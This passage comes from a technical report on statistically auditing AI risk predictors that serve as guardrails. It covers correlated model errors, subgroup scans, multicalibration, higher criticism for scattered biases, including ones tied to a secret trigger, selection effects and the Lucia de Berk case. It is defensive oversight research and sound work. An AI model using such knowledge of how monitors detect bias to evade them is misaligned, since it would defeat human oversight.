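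| Baseline | Shared low errors expected | Shared low errors needed for a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 40 | 56 |
| Correlation of 0.77 between error sizes | 124 | 141 |
| Correlation of 0.77 between yes-or-no low errors | 163 | 176 |

A count of 120 is unremarkable under either correlated baseline, but a count of 150 would be flagged under only one of them. Testing more queries would reduce the noise but wouldn't show the auditor which baseline is right.

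A similar problem affects the method in *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) for catching students who copy from AI, which uses exercises designed so that an AI assistant's answers form a recognizable pattern. Using teachers' estimates of how often real students would give those answers, the method detects at least 95% of simulated copying from three assistants and wrongly flags fewer than 0.08% of honest students. Under a more cautious assumption about honest students, it could wrongly flag up to about 2% of them. If 1% of students copy, the guaranteed share of flagged students who really copied falls from 93% to about 32%.

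Differences in query difficulty can also produce shared errors. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 queries are easy and 200 are hard, and each estimator errs low on 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones. Each estimator still makes 200 low errors. Even if their errors are independent within each group, they should share about 130 of them, two from the easy queries and 128 from the hard ones. An omega-style baseline accounts for this by giving each query its own probability.

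If the auditor estimates those probabilities from other language models, a blind spot that all the models share will look like a set of hard queries, and the baseline will hide the bias. The same problem arises when all 16 banks report low rates. Estimating the probabilities from people avoids this problem but may cause false flags, as it can in person-fit tests.

The auditor could instead compare queries about harm with equally difficult queries about harmless events. Suppose the estimators err low together on 120 of 1,000 harm queries but on only 70 of 1,000 matched harmless ones. If the queries are independent, the difference is nearly four standard deviations. The estimators' general similarity doesn't explain it, because that should affect both sets. But the same difference could appear if the harm queries were harder, so the comparison depends on how well the auditor has matched the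 queries.

Comparing many models also raises the chance of a false flag. Ten models make 45 pairs, so testing each pair at a false-positive rate of 0.001 gives up to a 4.5% chance of at least one false flag. Romero and colleagues recommend correcting for the number of comparisons. They also say that Colombia's testing agency uses copying indices to look for suspicious groups. If more than 60% of the students in an exam room appear to have cheated, the whole room must retake the exam under closer supervision.

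### When a second model can serve as a reference

A second model can reveal a low estimate only if its own estimate isn't also too low. In the example where each model makes 200 low errors, the second model could expose 160 of the predictor's errors if the two shared 40, 80 if they shared 120, and 37 if they shared 163.

The same limitation applies to an average shift. If the predictor's log-odds are 1.10 too low and the second model's are 0.80 too low, the gap between them is only 0.30. If both are 1.10 too low, the average gap is zero however many queries the auditor asks. The auditor also can't tell from a gap which model is wrong, because the second model could be overestimating.

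Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that a risk estimate is right, unless the auditor has shown that the second model is usually right when the predictor errs low. The auditor can test this with planted queries by checking the second model's answers to only those queries where the predictor's estimate was too low. High overall accuracy isn't enough, because a model that is right 95% of the time could still make most of the predictor's mistakes.

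Models from different companies may not be independent, as the similarity between Google's and Writer's models shows. A reference that relies on different evidence is more promising. For file deletions, this could be a record of past failures or an attempt to restore the backup. Such a reference also has errors, but they are less likely to share a cause with the models' errors. Credit default swaps provided this kind of check on Libor because investors set their prices, not the banks' own reports.

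Human judgment may not be independent either, because language models learn from human writing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared the models' average errors on five topics with those of Metaculus forecasters. The correlation was 0.87 on questions that closed before ChatGPT's release. On technology questions, both groups overestimated by about 25 percentage points. The correlation on later questions was −0.28, but five topics are too few to show whether the similarity disappeared.

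If nobody has seen a kind of attack, planted queries can show only that the second model avoids the predictor's mistakes on other harms. The auditor has to assume that the second model would also avoid the predictor's mistakes on the new attack, and that assumption is weakest if both models learned about attacks from the same published cases.

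## Finding a bias confined to a few queries

An auditor who averages over all queries can miss a bias confined to one topic or a few scattered queries, even with a reference that doesn't share the predictor's mistakes. Statisticians have developed ways to search for both kinds of bias, but few researchers have tried them on language models.

### How errors cancel

Suppose a predictor gives each of 10,000 actions a 1% risk of harm, but the real risk is 3% for the 2,000 actions that change a database and 0.5% for the other 8,000. The estimates imply 100 harms, and on average 60 + 40 = 100 occur, so the observed-minus-expected test detects no bias. For the database actions alone, the estimates imply 20 harms but 60 occur on average, an excess of nine standard deviations.

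Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found errors cancelling in this way. They studied a predictor of whether a language model's answers were correct, after adjusting it to be calibrated on each topic. For computer-security answers given 70% to 80% confidence, the average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% were right. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

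Checking one feature at a time may not be enough either. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical classifier that accepts only black men and white women. It accepts half of all men, half of all women, half of all black people and half of all white people, so it looks fair when race and sex are checked separately, but it rejects every black woman. Similarly, a predictor could underestimate the risk of deletions from servers and installations on laptops, and overestimate the risk of the other two combinations. Its errors would then cancel when averaged over each type of action or each type of machine.

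### Scanning for the worst subgroup

Zhang and Neill (2017), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, search combinations of features for the subgroup with the strongest evidence of bias. To look for underestimated risk, they give each subgroup $S$ the score

$$\text{score}(S)=\max_{q>1}\left[\ln q\sum_{i\in S}Y_i-\sum_{i\in S}\ln(1-\hat p_i+q\,\hat p_i)\right]$$

where $q$ is how many times higher the real odds are than the stated odds. For a fixed $q$, this is the logarithm of the payoff from betting against the predictor, with $q$ in place of $R$. Here, though, the auditor chooses both $q$ and the subgroup after seeing the outcomes, so a high score is not as impressive as the same payoff from a bet placed in advance.

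For example, suppose 400 deletions from shared folders each have a stated risk of 1%. The expected number of harms is 4, but 12 occur. The best-fitting $q$ is about 3.1, and the score is 5.3. If the auditor had picked this subgroup beforehand, the result would barely justify a flag at a false positive rate of 0.001.

But the auditor has looked at many subgroups. With four features of five values each, and a subgroup that may include any non-empty set of values for each feature, there are $31^4$ subgroups, or about 920,000. A fifth feature raises the number to nearly 29 million. Zhang and Neill avoid scoring them all with a search that improves one feature at a time:

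1. Start with a random subgroup.
2. Choose one feature, such as file type, and keep the allowed values of the others fixed. Find the set of file types that gives the highest score.
3. Do the same for each of the other features, and continue until the score stops rising.
4. Repeat from other random starting points and keep the best subgroup.

The second step is fast because the auditor can rank the file types instead of checking every combination. Each type has a largest value of $q$ at which it still adds to the total score. When the types are ranked from highest to lowest by that value, the best set always consists of some number of types from the top of the list. Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023) explain in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* that a feature with $m$ values therefore requires only $m$ checks instead of about $2^m$. For 20 file types, that is 20 checks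 instead of about a million. The search can still stop at a subgroup that no single change improves but that isn't the best overall, so it needs several starting points.

### Correcting for the search

Some subgroup will always look biased by chance, so Zhang and Neill simulate what the search would find if the predictor were right. They draw artificial outcomes from the stated probabilities, run the whole search on them, and record the highest score. After many repetitions, they compare the real highest score with the simulated ones. An auditor who wants a false positive rate of 0.001 needs at least 999 simulations. A search that sometimes misses the best subgroup is less likely to detect a real bias, but it does not raise the false positive rate, because the simulations use the same search.

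A cruder correction divides the false positive rate by the number of subgroups. For 920,000 subgroups and an overall rate of 0.001, the score would have to reach about 18. If the true risk is again three times the estimate, detecting the bias in the subgroup of deletions would take about 1,360 queries, with 41 harms where the estimates imply 14. The simulated threshold is usually lower because subgroups overlap, which makes their scores correlated.

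Zhang and Neill applied the scan to COMPAS, a commercial tool that sorts American defendants into ten groups by their risk of reoffending. They first assigned each group a probability that matched its average reoffending rate, so checking the group averages would have revealed no bias. The scan found that defendants with more than five prior offenses had an average predicted risk of 60% but a reoffending rate of 72%. For those with no prior offenses, the prediction was 38% and the rate was 29%. After the researchers corrected for prior offenses, the scan found that the new model still underestimated the risk for men under 25, predicting 50% when the actual rate was 60%.

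Simulations that added 1.5 to the log-odds of 100 cases compared the scan with lasso regression, a standard method for selecting a few important features and combinations. At a false positive rate of 5%, the lasso was better at detecting a bias that affected a single combination of two or three features. When the 100 cases were spread over several related combinations, the scan detected the bias about 60% of the time and the lasso about 25%.

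Kearns and colleagues object that searching all possible subgroups creates a severe multiple-testing problem and risks overfitting. The simulation deals with false flags, but it doesn't correct the estimated size of the bias, which will tend to be too large because the flagged subgroup is the most extreme one found. When Zhang and Neill held out half of their data, the subgroups found in the first half were biased in the same direction in the held-out half, but by less. An auditor should therefore test a flagged subgroup again on new queries. This second test also needs no correction for the search.

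Boxer and colleagues developed a version of the scan that can use differences in log-odds instead of outcomes, which suits an auditor with a trusted reference. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the predictor is 0.3 too low on one topic, an auditor who already suspects the topic needs about 210 queries from it for 90% power at a false positive rate of 0.001. An auditor who must search 920,000 subgroups needs about 590, even with the cruder correction for multiple testing. Not knowing the topic therefore raises the number of queries needed by less than a factor of three, as long as some combination of recorded features identifies the topic. The case for using either scan on an AI's risk estimates rests on argument rather than direct evidence.

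### Multicalibration and the cost of searching

An auditor can require the predictor to be calibrated on every group in a large collection, instead of looking for the single worst subgroup. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues call this multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). Within each group, the auditor checks that queries with the same estimate $v$ have an average real risk within a tolerance of $v$. The groups may overlap and may be as specific as "deletions on a server, at night, without a recent backup."

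Ordinary calibration is too coarse because a predictor can satisfy it by giving every member of a group the group's average risk. If half of all deletions have a backup and a 2% risk, and the other half have no backup and a 38% risk, a predictor that always gives 20% is calibrated on deletions overall. It is not calibrated on deletions without a backup, so it fails once the collection includes that group.

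The collection can't include every possible group. Any imperfect predictor underestimates risk for the group "queries that led to harm," but nobody could have identified that group in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore consider only groups that can be computed from information available when the predictor gives its estimate.

The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but the basic algorithm's running time grows with the number itself. For example, 40 yes-or-no features define about a trillion groups of the form "has all of these features." Kearns and colleagues note that estimating an average for each group takes a manageable amount of data, but checking every group may take too long.

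There is also probably no shortcut that always works. If an auditor labels each query by whether the estimate was too low, any rule that predicts the labels describes a biased group, so the auditor's task is to find such a rule. Computer scientists call this weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that does slightly better than chance whenever a good enough rule exists in some class. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that achieving multicalibration is as hard as this problem, and Kearns and colleagues proved the same for checking whether error rates are equal across groups. The problem is hard in the worst case, even for simple combinations of features. But ordinary machine-learning methods often solve it on real data. Kearns and colleagues, for example, used simple regressions to find unfairly treated subgroups in a dataset on crime.

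In practice, researchers often check a fixed list of interpretable groups, as *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) does. Fedorova and colleagues tested multicalibration on language models, including for detecting unsafe responses. They added groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it contained expressions of uncertainty or revisions of earlier claims. In their main experiments, which concerned whether answers were correct, adding these groups reduced the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone. An auditor of a guardrail could likewise record features of the predictor's written reasoning as well as each query's topic.

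Rare harms are difficult here too, because multicalibration usually measures error in percentage points, which hide large relative errors in small risks, as on a calibration plot. A smaller tolerance would catch these errors, but in the guarantee that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove for learning a multicalibrated predictor, making the tolerance ten times smaller multiplies the required data by about 300,000. This is an upper limit, and testing for a bias needs much less data than removing it, but the increase suggests that auditors of rare harms should measure errors in odds.

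### Testing whether any biased group exists

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, test whether a badly calibrated group exists without trying to identify it exactly. They train several models on part of the data to predict where the risk estimates are too low. They then use each model to rank the remaining cases from most to least suspicious and keep a running total of observed minus expected harms, giving more weight to cases with larger predicted errors. If a biased group is near the top of the ranking, the total rises through that group and then levels off or falls. The test statistic is the highest total reached under any model, and they set its threshold by simulating outcomes.

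Since the models were not trained on the second part of the data, the auditor has to correct only for the number of models and the choice of peak, not for every group the models could have found. In an audit of a model that predicts deaths, the method had more than twice the power of existing tests. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness for Skin Cancer Detection* (2025) applies the method to AI models that classify skin lesions. The method's tolerance is again a difference in probability, so it has to be very small when harms are rare.

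An auditor who can choose which queries to plant may not need much data. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026), the auditor picks a suspicious group of cases, tests one, and uses the result to choose the next group. Each test is a bet that the AI system performs below a required level on that group. The limit on the false positive rate holds even though the auditor changes groups and decides when to stop during the audit. The method sometimes reached a conclusion with only 20 observations.

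Such small samples are enough only when failures are common. Suppose a predictor should catch at least 90% of planted harms but catches only half of them on one topic. Once the auditor has found the topic, betting on a 50% catch rate yields 1,000-to-1 evidence against the 90% rate after about 14 queries on average. Reaching the same level of evidence from outcomes that a risk estimated at 0.5% is really 1% takes about 3,550 queries.

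Passing this kind of test shows that the predictor is sound only if the auditor's strategy would eventually have found a bad group if there were one. Zhou and colleagues warn against overclaiming when the strategy is weak. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) similarly cautions that an audit's failure to reject a model's confidence scores does not show that the model is safe for high-stakes use.

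### Higher criticism

All these searches fail if the biased queries have no recorded feature in common, as might happen if the bias depended on a secret trigger. The auditor then has only a long list of errors, a few of which may be too low because of bias rather than noise. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) studies the general form of this problem. Its examples include detecting a bioweapon attack from slightly raised symptoms in a few places, but applying its method to risk estimates is an extrapolation.

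For each query, the auditor subtracts the predictor's log-odds from the reference's and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the noise. This gives a residual, which is positive when the estimate is too low. If the predictor does not have the bias, the residuals follow a standard normal distribution. The auditor then finds each residual's p-value, the chance that noise alone would produce one at least that large.

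The name comes from the statistician John Tukey's story of a young psychologist who was proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many levels and keeps the largest excess. With the $n$ p-values sorted from smallest to largest,

$$\text{HC}=\max_i\ \frac{\sqrt n\left(i/n-p_{(i)}\right)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\left(1-p_{(i)}\right)}}$$

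where $i/n$ is the share of p-values no larger than $p_{(i)}$, and the maximum covers only the smaller p-values, for example the lower half.

Suppose 50 of 10,000 estimates are too low by 2.5 standard deviations. The average residual rises by only 1.25 times its standard error, which is easy to mistake for chance. But about 29 residuals exceed 3 standard deviations, compared with about 13.5 expected from noise alone. That count is 4.2 of its own standard deviations above what noise would produce, and the auditor doesn't have to know in advance that 3 is a good threshold.

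Even in data without bias, the smallest p-value occasionally makes HC very large, so a false positive rate of 0.001 would require a threshold above 30. Donoho and Jin therefore recommend leaving out p-values below $1/n$, which worked better in samples of moderate size. The auditor can find the threshold by simulation, as in a subset scan.

### The detection boundary

How large must a scattered bias be before any test can find it? Write the biased share of queries as $n^{-\beta}$, so that a larger $\beta$ means fewer biased queries, and let $\mu$ be the shift on each biased query in standard deviations. As $n$ grows, reliable detection is possible if $\mu$ is above

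$$\mu^*=\sqrt{2\,g(\beta)\ln n},\qquad g(\beta)=\begin{cases}\beta-\tfrac12 & \text{if }\tfrac12<\beta\le\tfrac34\\[4pt]\left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2 & \text{if }\tfrac34<\beta<1\end{cases}$$

and impossible if it is below. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) credits this boundary to Ingster and, independently, to Jin. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above it, without knowing how many queries are biased or by how much.

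With 10 biased queries among 10,000, the biased share is 0.001, so $\beta$ is 3/4. Both branches then give $g=1/4$, and the boundary is about 2.1 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 1 in log-odds, a shift of that size divides the odds by more than eight and turns a 20% risk into 2.8%. Yet it moves the overall average by only about 0.2 standard errors.

If $k$ queries are biased, the lower branch equals $\sqrt{2\ln n}-\sqrt{2\ln k}$. The first term is roughly the largest residual that noise produces among all $n$ queries, and the second is roughly the most that noise adds to any of the $k$ biased ones. Detection becomes possible when the most extreme biased query stands out from all the others, so a test on the single largest residual is enough. When $\beta$ is below 3/4, the biased queries can be detectable even if the bias is too small for any one of them to stand out, and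 higher criticism has an advantage over that test. Averages and Fisher's method, which combines p-values by adding their logarithms, are useless throughout this range.

The boundary describes the limit as $n$ grows, and detecting a bias in a real audit requires larger shifts. The last column of the table shows the shift at which a test on the largest residual has 90% power, with 10,000 queries and a false positive rate of 5%.

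| Biased queries | Shift at the boundary | Movement of the average at the boundary, in standard errors | Shift for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.06 | 4.9 |

With 10 biased queries and a shift right at the boundary, the same test would flag the predictor only about 16% of the time. Donoho and Jin warn that the sample size needed near the boundary can be enormous. In one of their calculations, the bias is theoretically detectable, but even with ten billion observations the expected signal is smaller than the level noise typically reaches.

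Above the boundary, the gain over averaging can be large. In the earlier example, where 10 scattered queries among 1,000 are each shifted by 3, a test on the average detects the bias about 24% of the time. A test on the largest residual detects it about 88% of the time at the same false positive rate.

These results assume that the noise is independent between queries and that the auditor knows its distribution, including how often extreme values occur. The second assumption is harder to meet. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, about 32 of 10,000 residuals will be above 3 even with no bias, a bigger excess than the 50 biased queries produced. One safeguard is to run the test on high errors too, because noise that is merely larger than expected should produce extra extreme values in both directions. The biased queries may also vary more or less than the others, which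 changes what is detectable. The review *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) discusses this case.

The auditor also needs a reference good enough to produce a meaningful residual for every query, which a second language model would rarely be.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

When risk estimates are checked against whether harm occurred, a bias scattered over a few queries can be undetectable, however large it is. Mukherjee, Pillai and Lin (2013) prove this in *Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression* for outcomes that each have a probability of 1/2 under the null hypothesis. If each of $n$ queries has one outcome and the number of biased queries is well below $\sqrt n$, every test becomes powerless as $n$ grows.

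Suppose 10,000 actions each have a stated risk of 50%, but 10 of them are certain to cause harm. The expected number of harms rises from 5,000 to 5,005, while chance moves the count by about 50, so the bias is too small to detect from the total. Looking at individual actions doesn't help either, because about half of the other actions also end in harm.

If the auditor can run each action many times in a sealed copy of the system, the repeats can solve the problem. With five runs each, about 312 of the ordinary actions will cause harm every time, so the 10 that are certain to cause harm remain hidden among them. With 20 runs each, an ordinary action will almost never cause harm every time, and the 10 stand out. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that all tests fail if the number of repeats is much smaller than $\ln n$, which is about 9 here. If the number of repeats is much larger, the boundary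 has the same form as Donoho and Jin's, apart from a constant factor, and a version of higher criticism reaches it.

The theorem does not cover rare harms, where bias can be easier to detect. If all 10,000 stated risks are 1% but 10 of the actions are certain to cause harm, the expected number of harms rises from 100 to about 110, which is only one standard deviation. But if the stated risks are 0.01%, the auditor expects only one harm, and ten more would be obvious. The more harms the auditor already expects, the harder the bias is to see. An auditor will soon catch a predictor that gives very low estimates for actions that are almost certain to cause harm, but may miss one that gives 1% for a few actions with a real risk of 20%.

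### Matching the test to the bias

The table shows which tests can detect each of the three shapes of bias. Unless otherwise noted, the figures assume 90% power, a false positive rate of 0.001 and, for residuals, noise with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds.

| Shape of bias | Tests that can detect it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| All estimates too low | Observed minus expected harms, betting, the recalibration intercept, or the average gap from a reference | About 4,800 outcomes if a stated risk of 0.5% is really 1%, or about 40 queries with known risks |
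| One topic, which the auditor already suspects | The same tests, on that topic alone | The same amounts, all from that topic |
| One topic, which the auditor has to find | Subset scan, multicalibration audit, or the ranking test by Feng and colleagues | Recorded features that identify the topic. With a trusted reference, a scan of 920,000 subgroups needs about three times as many queries from the topic |
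| Scattered queries, with a numerical reference | Higher criticism or the largest residual | A trusted reference for every query and known, independent noise. For 10 biased queries in 10,000, a shift of about 3.6 at a 5% false positive rate |
| Scattered queries, with only yes-or-no outcomes | Possibly none with one outcome per query; higher criticism with enough repeats | Many repeats of each query, or stated risks so low that the auditor expects almost no harms |

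## Ruling out innocent causes

A test can flag an unbiased predictor because the guardrail approves only low estimates. A new group of customers, a wider definition of harm or old training data can also cause this. The auditor should check for each of these before concluding that the predictor is biased.

### Approving only low estimates

Suppose half of all actions carry a 1% risk of harm and half carry 3%, and the predictor swaps the two labels 20% of the time. Of the actions it rates at 1%, a fifth really carry a 3% risk, so these actions cause harm 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4% of the time. A guardrail with a 2% threshold approves only these actions, so the operator sees 40% more harm than predicted. With about 13,000 approved actions, the observed-minus-expected test would have a 90% chance of flagging this predictor at a threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.001.

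Yet the swaps are symmetric, and whether the estimates look too low depends on how the auditor groups the actions.

| Actions | Average estimate | Share that cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 2% |
| Rated 1% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Rated 3% | 3% | 2.6% |
| Real risk of 1% | 1.4% | 1% |
| Real risk of 3% | 2.6% | 3% |

The low estimates are too low on average when we group actions by estimate, but the estimates for the safer actions are too high when we group them by real risk. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) similarly argues that random errors in recalling past events can explain apparently systematic biases in people's probability judgments.

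Outcomes from approved actions aren't enough to distinguish noise from a directional bias. Another predictor could never overrate a safe action but rate a quarter of the 3% actions at 1%, and its approved actions would also cause harm exactly 1.4% of the time. The two predictors differ on blocked actions, which would cause harm 2.6% of the time with symmetric swaps and 3% with the one-sided error. Telling those rates apart would take tens of thousands of outcomes from sealed copies of the system.

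Planted queries take much less effort. If the swaps are symmetric, about a fifth of queries with a known risk of 1% should get the 3% label, and the chance that none of 31 such queries gets it is only 0.001. Finding none would therefore be strong evidence against symmetric swaps.

Without planted queries, the auditor has to recover some of the hidden outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that even unlimited data on approved cases can leave the risk across all cases uncertain. The range of possible risks depends on how far the odds in hidden cases may differ from those in similar observed cases. If they may differ by up to a factor of two, an observed rate of 50% means the hidden rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67%. In an experiment that masked known loan repayments, recovering the most informative 16% of hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about the worst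 losses. Recovering outcomes at random removed only 16%.

Even when the cause is noise, approved actions are riskier than stated, so the estimates still need correcting. A predictor that allowed for its own noise would have estimated 1.4% and 2.6% instead of 1% and 3%.

### Correcting for selection

*Irrational Exuberance* (James, Radchenko and Rava, 2019) studies estimates that are unbiased in the usual sense, meaning that they are right on average for any given real probability. It uses the example of an investor who buys only bonds with an estimated default risk of 0.1%. In the paper's simulation, 0.4% of those bonds default.

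To correct an estimate $\hat p$, they calculate the average real probability $p$ among events that received that estimate:

$$E(p\mid\hat p)=\hat p+\gamma\left[\hat p(1-\hat p)\frac{d\ln f(\hat p)}{d\hat p}+1-2\hat p\right]$$

Here $\gamma$ measures the noise and $f$ describes how the estimates are distributed. If estimates near 0.1% are evenly spread, the term with $f$ vanishes, and a $\gamma$ of 0.003 raises 0.1% to about 0.4%. That noise is small in absolute terms, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 percentage points for an event with a real risk of 0.4%.

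James and colleagues then add a safety margin, because underestimating a small risk is a large relative error. In the swapping example, the margin would raise the corrected estimate from 1.4% to about 1.9%. The higher figure may suit an operator setting a threshold, but an auditor should compare the rate of harm with 1.4%, since using 1.9% could hide a real underestimate.

James and colleagues suggest choosing the value of $\gamma$ that best fits past outcomes. If the auditor fits it to the suspect predictor's own record, a downward shift will look like extra noise, and the correction will hide it. Their version for biased estimates doesn't solve this, because it assumes that errors are symmetric around 50%. It can describe a predictor that is too extreme or too cautious, but not one that lowers every estimate. Measuring the noise from repeated answers to reworded questions avoids this problem,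 though it misses any error that the predictor repeats every time.

Real forecasts have shown errors in both directions. James and colleagues examined the sports network ESPN's live forecasts for 1,722 college football games. Teams that ESPN gave less than a 2% chance in the final minute won more often than forecast, and the correction removed most of the discrepancy. But the website FiveThirtyEight was too cautious in 506 races in the 2018 American elections, where its favorites won more often than forecast. So estimates selected for being extreme aren't always too extreme.

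### Choosing the safest-looking plan

The effect is stronger if an agent considers several plans and proposes the one with the lowest risk estimate, because that estimate is probably too low. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this problem its name. It covers choosing the option with the highest estimated value, which tends to disappoint because its estimate was probably too high.

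With three equally good options and independent errors, the winning estimate is too favorable by an average of 0.85 standard deviations, and with 30 options by about two, according to the LessWrong post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. Suppose three plans each carry a 20% risk, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. The lowest of the three estimates will typically be about 9.7%, just under a 10% threshold. With 30 plans, it will be about 3%.

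The effect shrinks when one option is clearly better, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) explains that a simulation error had made the expected disappointment too small. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the correct figure is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22. When the values are two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21, not 0.05.

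Errors of this kind also accumulate over a series of choices. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes a decision tree in which someone picks the better-looking of two options at each branch. Each choice may be sensible, but adding up the estimates for the chosen options makes the whole tree look better than it is. If an agent always runs the safer-looking of two equally risky commands, its risk estimates for the commands it runs will be 0.56 standard deviations too low on average, however many it runs.

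The simplest check is to ask for a fresh estimate of the chosen plan's risk. Suppose the predictor, besides being noisy, underestimates risk by 0.3 on average. The lowest of its estimates for three equally risky plans will be about 1.15 too low on average. A fresh estimate of the chosen plan will be only 0.3 too low on average, because it has the same bias but not the noise that made the plan look safest. This works only if the noise in the fresh estimate is independent of the noise in the first.

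*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several corrections for experiments in which a company adopts the best-performing option. Choosing the option with one part of the data and evaluating it with another removed bias best when the options were similar, but the uncorrected estimate was best when they were very different.

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation before choosing. The weight on the estimate is

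$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+(\sigma_{\text{error}}/\sigma_{\text{true}})^2}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{error}}$ is the spread of the errors and $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ is the spread of the true values. The prior expectation gets the remaining weight. If plans typically carry a 20% risk and both spreads are 1 in log-odds, each gets half the weight, and an estimate of 5% becomes about 10%.

The two spreads are hard to know because, as the blogger titotal points out in *The best cause will disappoint you*, we usually observe only the estimates, which mix real differences with errors. Correlated errors reduce the curse, so a correction that assumes independence will overcorrect. *SAGE* (2026), a system for improving prompts, already uses this kind of correction in AI development. It shrinks the measured gains of the prompts it selects, because a naive total of 29.4% was too optimistic. Extending the correction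 to risk estimates is an inference.

### Changes in the queries, the records or the world

A predictor may start to look biased because the questions it receives have changed. Suppose it gives every deletion a 2% risk because the queries don't mention backups. At first, 90% of deletions have a backup and a 1% risk, and the rest have no backup and an 11% risk, so 2% is right on average. Then the operator signs up customers who rarely make backups, and the share of deletions without a backup rises to 30%. The average risk is now 4%, though the predictor hasn't changed.

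To check for this, the auditor can compare harm rates within each type of deletion before and after the change. If they are still 1% and 11%, the new mix explains the excess, and reweighting the new outcomes to match the old mix brings the average back to 2%. Both checks require a record of which deletions had backups. A change in the mix doesn't excuse a predictor that had access to the backup status but didn't use it.

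The theory behind LawZero's predictor allows for this problem. Bengio and colleagues argue that overconfident answers should become rare for the queries the system receives in deployment, but they accept that some will remain after any finite amount of training. If the queries that produce these answers become more common, the average error will grow.

A change in what counts as harm can also suddenly double the count. An operator might at first record only files that are lost for good, then start including files that take hours to restore. A better reporting tool has the same effect if it raises the share of harms that users report from half to all. To check for this, reviewers should reclassify a sample of old and new cases under one written definition, without knowing the date of each case or the predictor's estimate. The auditor also has to use the new tool to search the old logs for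 harms that nobody reported at the time.

The predictor's knowledge may be out of date. Suppose a storage service used to keep deleted files for 30 days but now keeps them for seven. A predictor trained before the change will underestimate the risk of any deletion that people take more than a week to notice. Bengio and colleagues assume that the laws governing events stay the same, but facts such as a company's retention period can still change. Outcomes observed after release can improve their predictor only in a later training run.

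An auditor can test whether outdated facts explain the low estimates by stating the new retention period in the query. If the estimates rise to the right level, missing information was the cause, but if they stay low, outdated facts are not the whole explanation. The auditor can also plot the error against the date, since an error from old data should begin when the facts changed. However, the predictor may look accurate on older cases only because it saw their outcomes in training. Asking another model is a weak check if both learned from the same old data.

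### The case of Lucia de Berk

A null hypothesis that leaves out ordinary variation can make an innocent pattern look almost impossible. In 2003, a Dutch court sentenced the nurse Lucia de Berk to life in prison for killing or trying to kill patients, after investigators noticed how many deaths and resuscitations had happened during her shifts. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, reanalyzed the figures, which covered 27 incidents in 1,734 shifts across three wards in two hospitals. De Berk worked 201 of those shifts and had 14 of the incidents, when an even spread would have given her about three.

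The court's statistical expert assumed that every shift had the same chance of an incident, whichever nurse was on duty, and that incidents were independent. He calculated a probability for each ward and multiplied the three together to get the figure used at trial, 1 in 342 million. Multiplying p-values this way is a mistake, because a nurse with an unremarkable p-value of 0.5 on each of 20 wards would get a product of about one in a million.

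Pooling the wards avoids that mistake but still gives 1 in 3.8 million under the same assumptions. Gill and colleagues then let the incident rate vary between nurses, using an exponential distribution. If a nurse should have $\lambda$ incidents on average, the chance of $k$ or more becomes

$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)^k=\left(\frac{3.13}{4.13}\right)^{14}\approx 0.021,$$

or 1 in 49. Nurses may differ because some call a doctor sooner than others, and a call to the doctor is how an event becomes an incident. Shifts differ too, since nights and weekends have different patients and staffing.

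The 1 in 49 figure also assumes that nurses' rates follow an exponential distribution. Under that distribution, one nurse in a random pair has at least twice the other's rate two-thirds of the time. Gill and colleagues knew of no research that had measured the real variation, so their calculation is better evidence that the trial figure was unreliable than that 1 in 49 is right. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), two of whom had been defense experts, similarly say in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case* that there is no single well-defined way to use statistics in such a case.

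The incident records were also unreliable. Investigators had no formal definition of an incident and relied partly on the memories of witnesses who knew de Berk was the suspect. According to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021), several medical experts classified incidents as suspicious explicitly because de Berk had been present. The children's hospital had also changed its policy on whether dying children should stay on the ward or go home, which probably changed the number of deaths there.

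On that ward, all eight recorded incidents happened during de Berk's shifts. The probability of this was about 1 in 9 million under the expert's model. Gill and colleagues recalculated it assuming that people had forgotten a few incidents from other shifts. The probability would rise to about 1 in 30,000 with four forgotten incidents and about 1 in 1,900 with eight.

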